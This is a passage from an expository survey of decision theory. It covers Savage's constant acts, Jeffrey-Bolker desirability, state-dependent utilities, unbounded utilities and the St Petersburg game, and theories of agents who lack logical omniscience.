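Now let X be any real number from −1 to 1, with intervals of equal length equally probable, and let Y again be X squared. The possible pairs (X, Y) form a piece of a parabola that runs from (−1, 1) down to (0, 0) and up to (1, 1).

The pair (X, Y) has no density on the plane because it is certain to lie on a curve. A density assigns a height to each point, and the probability of a region is the volume under those heights over the region. A curve has no area, so any density would give it probability zero. Mathematicians call such a distribution singular.

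The agent still hasn't ruled out any part of the curve. For continuous quantities, full support on a set means that every disc centred on a point of the set has positive probability, however small the disc, even though each single point has probability zero. The pair (X, Y) meets this condition on the curve because any disc centred on a point (x, x²) contains the part of the curve over some short interval around x, and X has a positive probability of falling in that interval. For example, the part of the curve where X lies between 0.5 and 0.6 has probability 0.05. The same reasoning works if Y is any other continuous function of X.

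The distribution is also not degenerate in either the narrow or the wide sense, because a parabola is neither a single point nor part of a straight line.

Expected utility needs no density on the plane either. The agent averages along the curve, using the density of X, which is 1/2:

EU(f) = ½ ∫ u(f(x, x²)) dx, with x running from −1 to 1.

If X, Y and a sure 0.3 are payoffs in units of utility, their expected utilities are 0, 1/3 and 0.3, so the agent ranks Y first and X last. As long as the expected utilities are finite, the ranking of options is complete and transitive, as it was with three pairs.

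Polson and Zantedeschi prove that any rule that maximises expected utility is still admissible if the states form a closed and bounded set, the distribution has full support on it, and payoffs vary continuously from state to state. The curve is closed and bounded. If a rival option were better at one point and never worse, it would also be better along a short stretch around that point. This stretch has positive probability, so the rival would have higher expected utility. The argument fails without continuity. A ticket that pays 1 only if X is exactly 0.5 dominates a ticket that never pays, but both have an expected utility of 0.

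As with the six pairs, an agent certain that Y = X² cannot also have full support on the rectangle where X runs from −1 to 1 and Y from 0 to 1. An agent that spread its probability evenly over this rectangle would give the curve Y = X² probability zero, so it would be certain that Y is not the square of X.

Conditioning on evidence of probability zero is harder to handle. Suppose the agent learns that Y is exactly 0.25, so X is either 0.5 or −0.5. The evidence and both candidate values have probability zero. The natural approach is to suppose that Y is within a small distance of 0.25, then let that distance shrink. This leaves two equally short intervals around 0.5 and −0.5, so each value gets probability 1/2. But if the agent learned the value from an instrument whose margin of error is twice as wide when X is positive as when it is negative, the same procedure would make 0.5 twice as probable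 as −0.5, however precise the instrument became. The joint distribution of X and Y does not determine which answer is right, so the agent must also consider how it obtained the evidence.

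## Payoffs tied to the events that decide them, 1965–2009

Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every act, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states. Some of these acts are impossible when an outcome and a state are logically related, as a number and its square are. Even when the acts are possible, a payoff may be worth more in one state than in another, which makes it hard to infer the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

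### Constant acts

A constant act yields the same outcome in every state. Savage used constant acts much as von Neumann and Morgenstern used degenerate lotteries. An agent who prefers "Cardiff whatever happens" to "Amsterdam whatever happens" ranks Cardiff as the better outcome. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that Savage's derivation of utilities needs every outcome to have a constant act, though he never listed this assumption as an axiom.

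Even Savage's own example of a decision poses a problem. A man, whom Gaifman and Liu call John, has to finish an omelette. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is on the table.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
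| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

With six outcomes and two states, Savage's theory has 36 acts. Each outcome is listed under only one state. If it can occur only in that state, just nine of the 36 acts are possible, and none of the six constant acts is. For example, the constant act for the six-egg omelette would have to yield a good six-egg omelette even when one of the six eggs is rotten.

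Vaguer outcomes would make constant acts possible, but the value of those outcomes would then depend on the state. Savage imagined someone who must buy either a tennis racket or a bathing suit before a picnic, without knowing where the picnic will be. She can own a racket anywhere, but it is worth little on a beach. Savage therefore wanted outcomes such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. The value of these outcomes doesn't depend on the state because they include the location, but for the same reason no act can yield either of them at every location.

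Schipper (2016) shows in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* that the problem is general. Suppose an agent can own a firm or not, and will end up with either 100 dollars or nothing. If a state specifies what each action would lead to, there are four states: both actions pay, only owning pays, only not owning pays, or neither pays. An act assigns 100 dollars or nothing to each state, which gives 16 possible acts. Only four are consistent with how the states are defined, because no act can yield nothing where both actions pay, or 100 dollars where neither does. This rules out both constant acts, which yield the same amount in every state.

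Suppose the agent ranks only the four possible acts. These acts all have the same outcome in the state where both actions pay, and they all have the same outcome in the state where neither pays. Both states are therefore null under Savage's definition, whatever the agent believes about them. The agent's preferences can show only whether it thinks the state where only owning pays is more likely than the state where only not owning pays.

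### Are impossible acts useful fictions?

Robert Aumann raised the matter with Savage in a 1971 letter, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). According to Schipper, one of Aumann's examples of a nonsensical act was "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise". Savage replied that the difficulties were serious, but that he could live with them until something better came along. He saw his theory as a framework into which real decisions could be fitted, and thought some departure from common sense was acceptable for that purpose. He was willing to talk of being hanged without damage to his health so that the theory could cover the danger of being hanged.

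On this defence, constant acts are fictions that nobody ever has to choose. They serve only to give each outcome a single utility, which the agent then uses to compare the acts it can actually perform. Schipper adds that people may already choose between impossible acts, since real contracts sometimes contain contradictions and the parties end up in court. But a party to such a contract gets whatever the court decides, which is a possible outcome, so choosing the contract doesn't show a preference for an impossible outcome.

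Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object that John must not only imagine a miraculous omelette but also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options. They also think John forms his preferences by considering how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much he minds washing a saucer. If so, he can work out a preference about the miracle from utilities he already has, and the fiction is harmless. But Savage's theorem is meant to derive utilities from preferences, and an agent with no prior utilities has nothing from which to work out its preferences about miracles.

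### Making do with two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu reduce the need for such fictions by requiring only two constant acts, one better than the other. They derive probabilities by Savage's method of comparing bets, using these two outcomes as the prizes. They then measure the utility of any other outcome only in states where some act actually yields it.

Suppose the worse prize has utility 0 and the better one has utility 1, and John thinks the egg is good with probability 0.8. To measure the utility of the six-egg omelette, he considers an act that yields the omelette if the egg is good and the worse prize if it is rotten. Suppose he finds this act as good as a bet that yields the better prize with probability 0.6 and the worse one otherwise. The omelette contributes 0.6 to the act's expected utility, so its utility is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. John doesn't have to consider a good omelette made with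 a rotten egg to measure this utility.

The tradeoff is that the theorem covers only acts with finitely many outcomes. Gaifman and Liu consider this enough for any decision a person actually faces. Their 2015 paper extends the method to acts with an infinite list of outcomes, provided their expected utility is a convergent sum.

Gaifman and Liu's method needs two constant acts, but Schipper's full set of states allows none, because it always includes a state where every action leads to the same outcome. The method also assumes that the better prize is better by the same amount in every state. If it isn't, the probabilities inferred from the bets are wrong.

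### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided constant acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker provided the representation theorem. In their theory, the agent ranks propositions. Roughly, the agent prefers A to B if it would be better news that A is true than that B is true. States, outcomes and acts are all propositions, such as "the egg is rotten", "I eat a six-egg omelette" and "I throw the egg away". The agent doesn't have to rank a good omelette made with a rotten egg, because the proposition describing it is a contradiction.

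Each proposition A in the ranking has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A). If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose again that X is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and that the desirability of each value is the value itself. Then the desirability of "X is at least 0" is

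(1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 1/3.

This is less than the desirability of "X is 1" and more than that of "X is 0". An "or" statement always ranks between its two parts, or level with both if they are equally desirable.

The rule also applies to choices. The desirability of John breaking the egg into the bowl is the average desirability of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that he does so. Because these probabilities are conditional on the act, an act can rank highly just because it would be evidence of something good that it does nothing to cause. Jeffrey came to doubt that people should always choose the act that would be the best news.

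Logically equivalent propositions have the same probability and desirability. If Y is the square of X, then "Y is 0" is equivalent to "X is 0", and "Y is 1" is equivalent to "X is 1 or −1". The desirability of "Y is 1" is therefore (−1/4 + 1/4)/(1/2) = 0. An agent that would be more pleased to hear that Y is 0 than that X is 0 violates the theory, even if the rest of its ranking is consistent.

In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition with probability zero has no desirability, because the averaging rule would require dividing by zero. The ranking therefore excludes contradictions and anything else the agent is certain is false. An agent certain that X is not −1 has no attitude to "X is −1", whereas in Savage's theory it is indifferent about what acts yield in that case. If X can be any real number between −1 and 1, with the uniform distribution used earlier, "X is exactly 0.5" has no desirability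 either, but "X is between 0.5 and 0.6" does. The agent has full support on the propositions in its ranking only because the theory leaves out those with probability zero.

The essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives two reasons for preferring this theory to Savage's. Savage's agent has no probabilities for its own acts, because acts aren't among the events. The agent must also rank acts it considers impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss.

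### What Bolker's theorem requires

Bolker assumed that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that "A or B" ranks between A and B when the two are incompatible. He also assumed that the agent can divide every proposition in the ranking into more specific ones without end. This plays a similar role to Savage's assumption about finely divided events.

Bolker's remaining condition makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally desirable and incompatible, and C is better than either and incompatible with both. If A is more probable than B, then A lowers the average desirability more when combined with C, so "A or C" ranks below "B or C". If the two combinations rank equally, A and B must be equally probable. Bolker required this test for equal probability to give the same result for every such C.

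If an agent meets these conditions, there are a probability function and a desirability function that obey the averaging rule, and the agent ranks propositions by their desirability. In general, other pairs of functions also fit the same ranking.

### One ranking, several probabilities

If P and V fit a ranking, so do the functions

P′(A) = P(A)·(c·V(A) + d)

V′(A) = (a·V(A) + b) / (c·V(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, which ensures that V′ ranks propositions in the same order as V. Second, c·V(A) + d must be positive for every proposition in the ranking, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Third, c·V(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that P′(T) is 1. Bolker's theorem implies that all pairs that fit the ranking are related in this way.

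Multiplying the two formulas shows why the averaging rule still holds. P′(A)·V′(A) equals P(A)·(a·V(A) + b), so the sum of these products for A and B is a·[P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] + b·[P(A) + P(B)]. The sum of the new probabilities is the same expression with c and d in place of a and b. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the V′ that the formula assigns to "A or B".

In the example, V(T) is 0, so d must be 1. Choosing a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2 gives the second pair of columns below.

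| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is −1 | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| X is at most 0 | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| X is 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Y is 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X is −1, 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X is at least 0 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| X is 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |

Both desirability functions rank the seven propositions in the same order. But under P, X is as likely to be 1 as −1, while under P′ it is three times as likely to be 1. In the second description, the bad news is twice as bad and half as probable. So the ranking does not even determine whether one proposition is more probable than another.

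The probabilities are unique exactly when desirability has no upper or lower limit. When V(T) is 0, the first formula becomes P′(A) = P(A)·(1 + c·V(A)). A proposition with desirability 1,000 rules out any c of −1/1,000 or below, and one with desirability −1,000 rules out any c of 1/1,000 or above. If desirability is unlimited in both directions, only c = 0 remains, and P′ is the same as P. If it has a limit on one side, other values of c remain possible. For example, if no proposition has a desirability below −1, c can be any number between 0 and 1.

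It seems odd that an agent should need limitlessly good and bad prospects to have definite beliefs. One alternative is to start from both the agent's preferences and its judgements about which propositions are more probable. In the example, the judgement that X is as likely to be 1 as −1 rules out every value of c except 0. But this approach takes some judgements of probability as basic, so it cannot derive probabilities from preferences alone.

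### Dollars and yen

Savage's probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same value in every state. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used exchange rates to show how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one of two possible states and 200 yen in the other. An agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays 1 dollar in the first state and one that pays 1 dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same value to the agent in both states, the agent assigns each state probability 1/2.

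The same tickets pay 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second. If the yen instead has the same value in both states, and utility is proportional to the amount, the second ticket's prize is worth twice as much as the first's. The agent can be indifferent between the tickets only if the first state is twice as probable as the second, which gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

This works for every combination of payments. Suppose an option pays x₁ dollars in the first state and x₂ dollars in the second, which is y₁ = 100x₁ yen and y₂ = 200x₂ yen. Then

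½·x₁ + ½·x₂ = ½·(y₁/100) + ½·(y₂/200) = (3/400)·(⅔·y₁ + ⅓·y₂).

The factor 3/400 only changes the unit of utility, so all options rank in the same order under both descriptions. The ranking satisfies the same axioms whichever currency describes the prizes, and no choice between the options can show which currency has constant value.

*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) gives the general argument. If an agent obeys Savage's axioms, with probability p for some state and utility u for outcomes, one can replace p with any other positive probability q and replace u in that state with (p/q)·u. Since q·(p/q)·u = p·u, every act keeps its expected utility. If no state is null, one can even assign the same uniform probabilities to all agents who obey Savage's axioms and attribute all their differences to what they value.

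Savage's axioms exclude some ways in which the value of an outcome can depend on the state. For example, they rule out preferring a racket to a bathing suit in one state and the suit to the racket in another. But they allow the scale of value to change from one state to the next, which preserves the order of the outcomes. According to Baccelli, no stricter axioms about preferences between acts could exclude such a change either.

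Aumann gave Savage a more personal example. A man's wife needs an operation that he thinks she has a 1/2 chance of surviving. Suppose winning 100 dollars would be worth 3 units of utility to him if she lives, but only 1 if she dies. A ticket that pays 100 dollars if she lives is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 to him. A ticket that pays 100 dollars with a known chance w, whatever happens to her, is worth w × (½ × 3 + ½ × 1) = 2w. He is therefore indifferent between the two tickets when w is 3/4. Someone who measured his beliefs in this way would conclude that he thinks she has a 3/4 chance of survival, when he thinks it is 1/2.

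### Null events and indifference

An event may be null because the agent is certain it will not happen, which is the usual explanation, or because the agent thinks it could happen but values all outcomes equally in that case. Baccelli concludes that preferences do not determine which states have probability zero. Any probabilities that fit the preferences must be positive for every state that isn't null, but they can be positive for null states too.

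This weakens the case against the agent who prices both X and Y at 0.5 and therefore seemed certain that X is not −1. Suppose that if X is −1, a comet will destroy the agent's town and money will be worthless. The agent could give X = −1 a substantial probability and still be willing to buy X and sell Y at those prices.

Some conflicts remain even when the value of a prize depends on the outcome. In the ordering of the five runners, a bet's value depends on each runner's probability of winning multiplied by the value of the prize if that runner wins. These five products would have to satisfy the same four inequalities as the probabilities did, and no numbers can. Similarly, prices of 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y remain incoherent if the value of money varies with X, because this only changes the weights on the possible pairs, and no weighted average of those pairs gives the two prices.

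Preferences reveal more about desires than about beliefs. Rescaling utility in any non-null state doesn't change the order of outcomes, the order of the gaps between them, or, for money prizes, the standard measure of risk aversion. Baccelli observes that this is all most decision theorists want from a utility function, whereas the same freedom to rescale leaves probabilities almost entirely undetermined.

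Baccelli adds that probabilities and utilities may vary with the act. A manager who works hard may make a profit more likely but enjoy it less. Suppose someone values a project at 0.6. They may think it has a 0.6 chance of success and that success is worth 1, or that their effort raises the chance to 0.75 but reduces the value of success to 0.8. In both cases, the chance multiplied by the value is 0.6. Such changes can cancel out for every act, leaving preferences that obey all of Savage's axioms.

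### Is there a fact about which probabilities are right?

Tsakas (2023) states that choices between acts can identify an agent's beliefs only if one assumes, independently of those choices, that utility does not depend on the state. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, sets out a strategy for identifying beliefs without this assumption, but it requires preferences that choices cannot reveal. The husband, for instance, can compare how much he would value 100 dollars if his wife were alive with how much he would value it as a widower, but no bet lets him choose between those situations.

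*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that two descriptions can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On that view, the husband really believes that the chance is 1/2, and an interpretation that gives him 3/4 is mistaken even though it predicts all his bets. Savage can't give this reply because he reduced probabilities to preferences. On his view, treating dollars rather than yen as constant in value must be a convention.

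Whether an agent's preferences conflict with its probabilities can depend on which currency is taken to have constant value. Suppose someone gives the two exchange rates probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and is indifferent between the two dollar tickets. This indifference conflicts with the probabilities if dollars have constant value for that person, but follows from them if yen do. Showing a conflict therefore requires knowing what the payoffs are worth in each state, as well as the probabilities and preferences.

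### Payoffs without a limit

Even payoffs measured in units of utility can cause conflicts if they have no upper limit. Expected utility is usually thought to imply that two payoffs with the same chances of the same amounts are equally good. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), in *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables*, found that this principle can conflict with the logical relations between payoffs.

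Their example uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The payoff Z is 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, and 2ⁿ if it comes on the nth, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Each possible toss adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the average, so the average is infinite.

Now let C be another fair coin, independent of the game, and let X and Y be two new payoffs.

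| Payoff | C lands heads | C lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2Z |
| Y | 2Z | 2 |
| X + Y | 2 + 2Z | 2 + 2Z |

X pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 (when C lands tails and Z is 2), 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. X therefore has the same distribution as Z, and so does Y. Yet X + Y − 2Z equals 2 however the coins land.

Suppose an agent accepts the following:

- Payoffs with the same distribution are equally good.
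- If two payoffs are equally good, the difference between them is exactly as good as nothing.
- A payoff of 2 for certain is better than nothing.

By the first assumption, X, Y and Z are equally good. The second then implies that X − Z is as good as nothing, and so is Z − Y. Since indifference is transitive, these two differences are as good as each other. Applying the second assumption again, the difference between them must be as good as nothing too. But

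(X − Z) − (Z − Y) = X + Y − 2Z = 2,

so a sure 2 is as good as nothing, which contradicts the third assumption.

The clash resembles the ticket swaps in the race. Someone who holds both X and Y, and is indifferent to exchanging either for Z, could exchange both and end up with 2Z. Each exchange looks fair on its own, but together they leave the person with exactly 2 less, whatever happens. The separate distributions of X, Y and Z aren't enough to show this loss, because it depends on which combinations of the three values are possible.

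### Which assumption should go?

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed that an agent who keeps the other two assumptions must give up the first. The values of X − Z and Y − Z must then add up to 2, so at least one of these exchanges is worth 1 or more. An agent who treats the two sides of the coin alike would value each exchange at exactly 1, even though the payoff it gives up and the one it receives have identical odds. These can't be preferences over lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because X and Z are the same lottery.

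The blog post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its proof assumes that the agent has preferences over arbitrary probability distributions, and its author suggests that anyone with unbounded utilities should reject that assumption.

An agent could instead give X, Y and Z the same infinite value, and deny that the differences between them have any definite value. But infinity plus 2 is still infinity, so ranking by expected utility would make Z and Z + 2 equally good, even though Z + 2 always yields more. Whatever Z yielded, the agent would also give up slightly more than that amount for a new game. If Z turned out to be 1,024, for example, it would give up 1,025.

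Bounded utilities avoid the clash because every payoff then has a finite average. Whatever payoff one starts with in place of Z, X has an average of

E[X] = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2E[Z] = 1 + E[Z].

If E[Z] is finite, E[X] is 1 more than E[Z], so X and Z can't have the same distribution. For example, if the St Petersburg game ends after ten tosses and pays nothing when none lands heads, its average payoff is 10. The payoff X built from it has the distribution of an eleven-toss game, which has an average payoff of 11. Adding a toss leaves the distribution unchanged only when the number of tosses has no limit.

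An agent with bounded utility can still face gambles whose money prizes have no limit. If X, Y and Z are amounts of money, they again have the same distribution, and the agent can be indifferent between them. But the value of two of these gambles together is no longer the sum of their separate values, so the agent can prefer X and Y together to two copies of Z, as it should, since the first pair always pays 2 more.

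Peter Fishburn showed in a 1970 book that Savage's axioms already require utility to be bounded. Gaifman and Liu's theory avoids the conflict without that requirement, because the St Petersburg game has infinitely many outcomes and its expected utility does not converge.

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory needs unbounded desirabilities to make probabilities unique, but it doesn't need a St Petersburg game. Propositions can be arbitrarily good or bad if their probabilities fall fast enough. If the propositions with desirabilities 2, 4, 8 and so on have probabilities proportional to 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, their contributions to the average halve at each step and have a finite sum. The same can hold for ever worse propositions. Every proposition in the ranking then has a finite desirability, and the agent's preferences still determine its probabilities. But the agent must be certain that it will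 never play a game like Z, because the ranking can't include a proposition with infinite desirability.

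## Agents who do not know the logical relations, 1967–2021

The theorems of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage assume that agents know which combinations of values are possible. In 1967 Savage acknowledged that this is a demanding assumption. To comply fully with his theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to think that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

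### What coherence demands of a bettor

Suppose the digit is 3, and a bettor who has not calculated it prices a ticket on each of the ten digits at 0.1. Buying the ticket on 7 at that price is a sure loss, since it can never pay, and so is selling the ticket on 3, since it always pays 1. The only coherent prices are 1 for the ticket on 3 and 0 for the other nine, and the bettor can find them only by a long calculation.

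For some statements, nobody knows what calculation to do. The P versus NP problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but no one has proved it. If mathematics settles the question, coherence requires an agent to be certain of the correct answer. An expert who is 95% confident that the answer is no is therefore incoherent whichever answer is correct, while someone who is certain of the correct answer for bad reasons is not.

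### Coherence relative to what someone has worked out

The philosopher Ian Hacking quoted Savage's remark and replied to it in the same year. A set of bets guarantees a loss if it loses money in every possible case, so the sure-loss argument depends on which cases count as possible. Hacking counted every case that a person has not yet ruled out, even if it is logically impossible, and called these cases personally possible. People rule out cases by reasoning as well as by looking, remembering and listening to others.

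In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) develops this idea with the example of a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables. The student has to find out whether the formula (((p → q) → p) → p) is always true, and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. This seems reasonable, but the usual standard of coherence requires the student to be certain before drawing up the table.

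Hacking's standard becomes stricter as a person learns more logic. Pettigrew imagines someone with opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". If the person has not noticed this, all eight combinations of truth values are open, and any probabilities are coherent, even if C gets a lower probability than A. Once the person notices, only four combinations remain. The probability of C must then be at least as high as that of A and that of B, and no higher than their sum. If the person also learns that A and B cannot both be true, three combinations remain and the probability of C must equal the sum.

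This approach gives up a common standard for everyone. The same probabilities can be coherent for a beginner and incoherent for the beginner's teacher. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worries that this removes the requirement to be certain of logical truths entirely, since any claim might be false as far as somebody can tell. Pettigrew answers that this does not leave any particular person free to doubt everything. He has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he must be certain of it. He could still break the rule if a lapse left him only half confident of what he had proved. However, the rule is only as definite as the list of cases a person has ruled out, and Pettigrew leaves open exactly what it takes to rule a case out.

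### Implication as a further uncertain claim

Garber proposed a different solution in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), starting from a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Conditioning on evidence that already has probability 1 changes no probabilities, so the anomaly should not have made Einstein any more confident in his theory. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that the theory implied the anomaly. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he thought of the theory.

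To represent such discoveries, Garber adds sentences of the form "A implies B" to those the agent has probabilities for. He treats each of them as an unanalysed whole that may be true or false, like "it will rain tomorrow". This would make no sense for a scientific robot whose language could express everything, but Garber thinks of probability theory as more like a hand-held calculator. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, and the possible cases are all the combinations of truth values for those sentences. Coherence then leaves the probability of "A implies B" open. To give the word "implies" some of its usual meaning, Garber adds the condition

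P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

An agent that is certain of A and certain that A implies B must be certain of B. Garber proved that an agent can satisfy this condition and still be uncertain about every implication except the claim that a tautology implies a contradiction, to which it must give probability zero.

Here is his numerical example, in which a scientist is already certain of the evidence.

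| | Theory implies the evidence | Theory does not imply it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Theory false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The theory starts with a probability of 0.4. When the scientist discovers that it implies the evidence, conditioning raises this to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The expert on P versus NP can use the same method by assigning probability 0.95 to "the axioms of mathematics imply that P differs from NP". If the expert is certain of the axioms, Garber's condition requires a probability of at least 0.95 for "P differs from NP".

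Garber's agent must still be certain of every tautology built from its basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not", so the student with the truth table remains incoherent. The agent may also be certain of "if A then B" because it is a tautology, yet be unsure whether A implies B. Garber sees no formal contradiction in this and suggests an optional rule to exclude it. His theorems show only that discovering an implication can raise confidence in a theory, so whether it did so for Einstein is a question for historians.

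Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve Glymour's puzzle. He thinks ordinary probability theory can handle the puzzle. If he is right, Garber's approach loses its main application, but someone who is unsure whether one claim implies another still needs a way to express that doubt.

Pettigrew thinks both approaches are needed. A scientist who is certain of the evidence already gives probability zero to "theory true, evidence false", so the scientist learns nothing by ruling that case out. Representing the discovery that the theory implies the evidence therefore requires a separate sentence, as Garber proposed. But someone who has the sentence "A implies B" and does not yet understand it must first rule out the case where A and that sentence are true and B is false. None of the three sentences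 expresses this, so the person must rule it out directly, as Hacking's approach allows.

### An agent that has not noticed the square

Let X again be −1, 0 or 1, and let Y be its square, but suppose the agent has not noticed the connection. It thinks X is probably 1, considers Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, and treats the two as independent. The table gives its probabilities for the six pairs. These imply prices of 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y, the incoherent prices from the earlier example. The third column gives the agent's gain if it buys X and sells Y at those prices.

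| Pair (X, Y) | Agent's probability | Agent's gain | Logically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.05 | −1.1 | No |
| (−1, 1) | 0.05 | −2.1 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | −0.1 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | −1.1 | No |
| (1, 0) | 0.35 | 0.9 | No |
| (1, 1) | 0.35 | −0.1 | Yes |

The agent's expected gain is 0, so it considers the bet fair. Its prices are coherent relative to the six pairs, and even strictly coherent, because it gives each pair positive probability. But it can win only if the pair is (1, 0), which is impossible. Anyone who knows that Y is the square of X can therefore sell this agent a bet that is sure to lose.

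This does not obviously make the agent irrational. Anyone who has seen how a coin landed can also sell a bet that is sure to lose to someone who has not, which only shows that the buyer knows less. Pettigrew argues that being rational means doing one's best with limited resources, as judged from one's limited perspective. By that standard, a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every case the agent has not ruled out. Refusing this bet would not be better at (1, 0), so accepting it passes the test.

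Garber sees no important difference between the buyer of the coin bet, who lacks an observation, and this agent, who could have worked out the relation by thought alone. He finds it absurd to call people irrational for not knowing the smallest prime number above one million while excusing them for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has, since finding out either takes work.

Still, an agent can deserve criticism for not checking whether a logical relation holds. Pettigrew proposes to judge this with a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good about the value of information. In the example, the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Y equals X squared. It expects to lose 0.3 on the bet if it does and to gain 0.3 if it does not. If the agent checks first and bets only when Y does not equal X squared, its expected gain is 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15, compared with 0 if it bets without checking.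 So by its own probabilities, it should check when checking costs less than 0.15. By the same reasoning, Savage's bettor can be excused for not calculating when the calculation costs more than the prize.

If the agent notices the relation, conditioning on it gives the three possible pairs probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The price of X stays at 0.6 and the price of Y rises to 0.8, and these prices are coherent.

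### Lipman's derivation of impossible states

Hacking and Garber started from an agent's probabilities, but Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, started from preferences, as Savage had. In his main example, someone can take either 100 dollars or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and otherwise contains 200 dollars. If the digit is not 1, the box contains 200 dollars in every consistent state, so in Savage's theory it is equivalent to 200 dollars for certain. But many people would take the 100 dollars, because for all they know the box is empty.

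To represent these people, the theory needs a state in which the box is empty. Philosophers call such states impossible possible worlds, because logic rules them out but the agent has not. Lipman saw three problems with adding them to Savage's list of states. First, an agent that could bet on each of the first 10,000 digits would need at least 100,000 states instead of the single possible one, and would have to rank every act defined on them, which is a strange demand to make of a limited reasoner. Second, it is unclear where to stop, since a sufficiently confused agent might need a state in which 200 times 1 is not 200. Third, Savage's axioms require sensible preferences given any event, even the event that envelope A holds 10 dollars more than B, B 10 more than C, and C 10 more than A.

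Lipman's agent therefore ranks only ordinary acts, which assign outcomes to the logically possible states, but it has a separate ranking for each consistent set of information it might receive. Each ranking reflects what the agent would prefer once it had stopped thinking about that information.

The example of a number X and its square Y shows how such rankings lead to impossible states. "Y is 1" and "X is not 0" are logically equivalent because they are true in the same possible states. The agent chooses between 0.1 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if X is 0. After learning that X is not 0, it takes the certain 0.1. After learning that Y is 1, it takes the ticket, because it still thinks X has a 0.2 chance of being 0. No probabilities for the three possible pairs (X, Y) can explain both choices, since either piece of information leaves the same two pairs possible. Lipman therefore adds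 a state in which one of the two sentences is true and the other is false, such as (0, 1).

A further comparison can show which inferences an agent makes. A second agent might also react differently to the two sentences, but once it knows that X is not 0, learning that Y is 1 never changes its preferences. This agent evidently infers that Y is 1 when X is not 0, but does not make the reverse inference. It needs a state in which Y is 1 and X is 0, but none in which Y is 0 and X is not 0.

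Lipman counts information I as at least as informative to the agent as information J if the agent responds to I alone exactly as it responds to I and J together. There is a set of states that reflects exactly the equivalences the agent recognises if and only if two conditions hold. This ordering must be transitive, and I must be at least as informative as J exactly when I is at least as informative as each item in J.

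Suppose these conditions hold, and a utility function can represent each of the agent's rankings. Lipman proved that, under either of two further technical assumptions, the agent then prefers f to g given I exactly when

E[u(h(f)) | I] > E[u(h(g)) | I].

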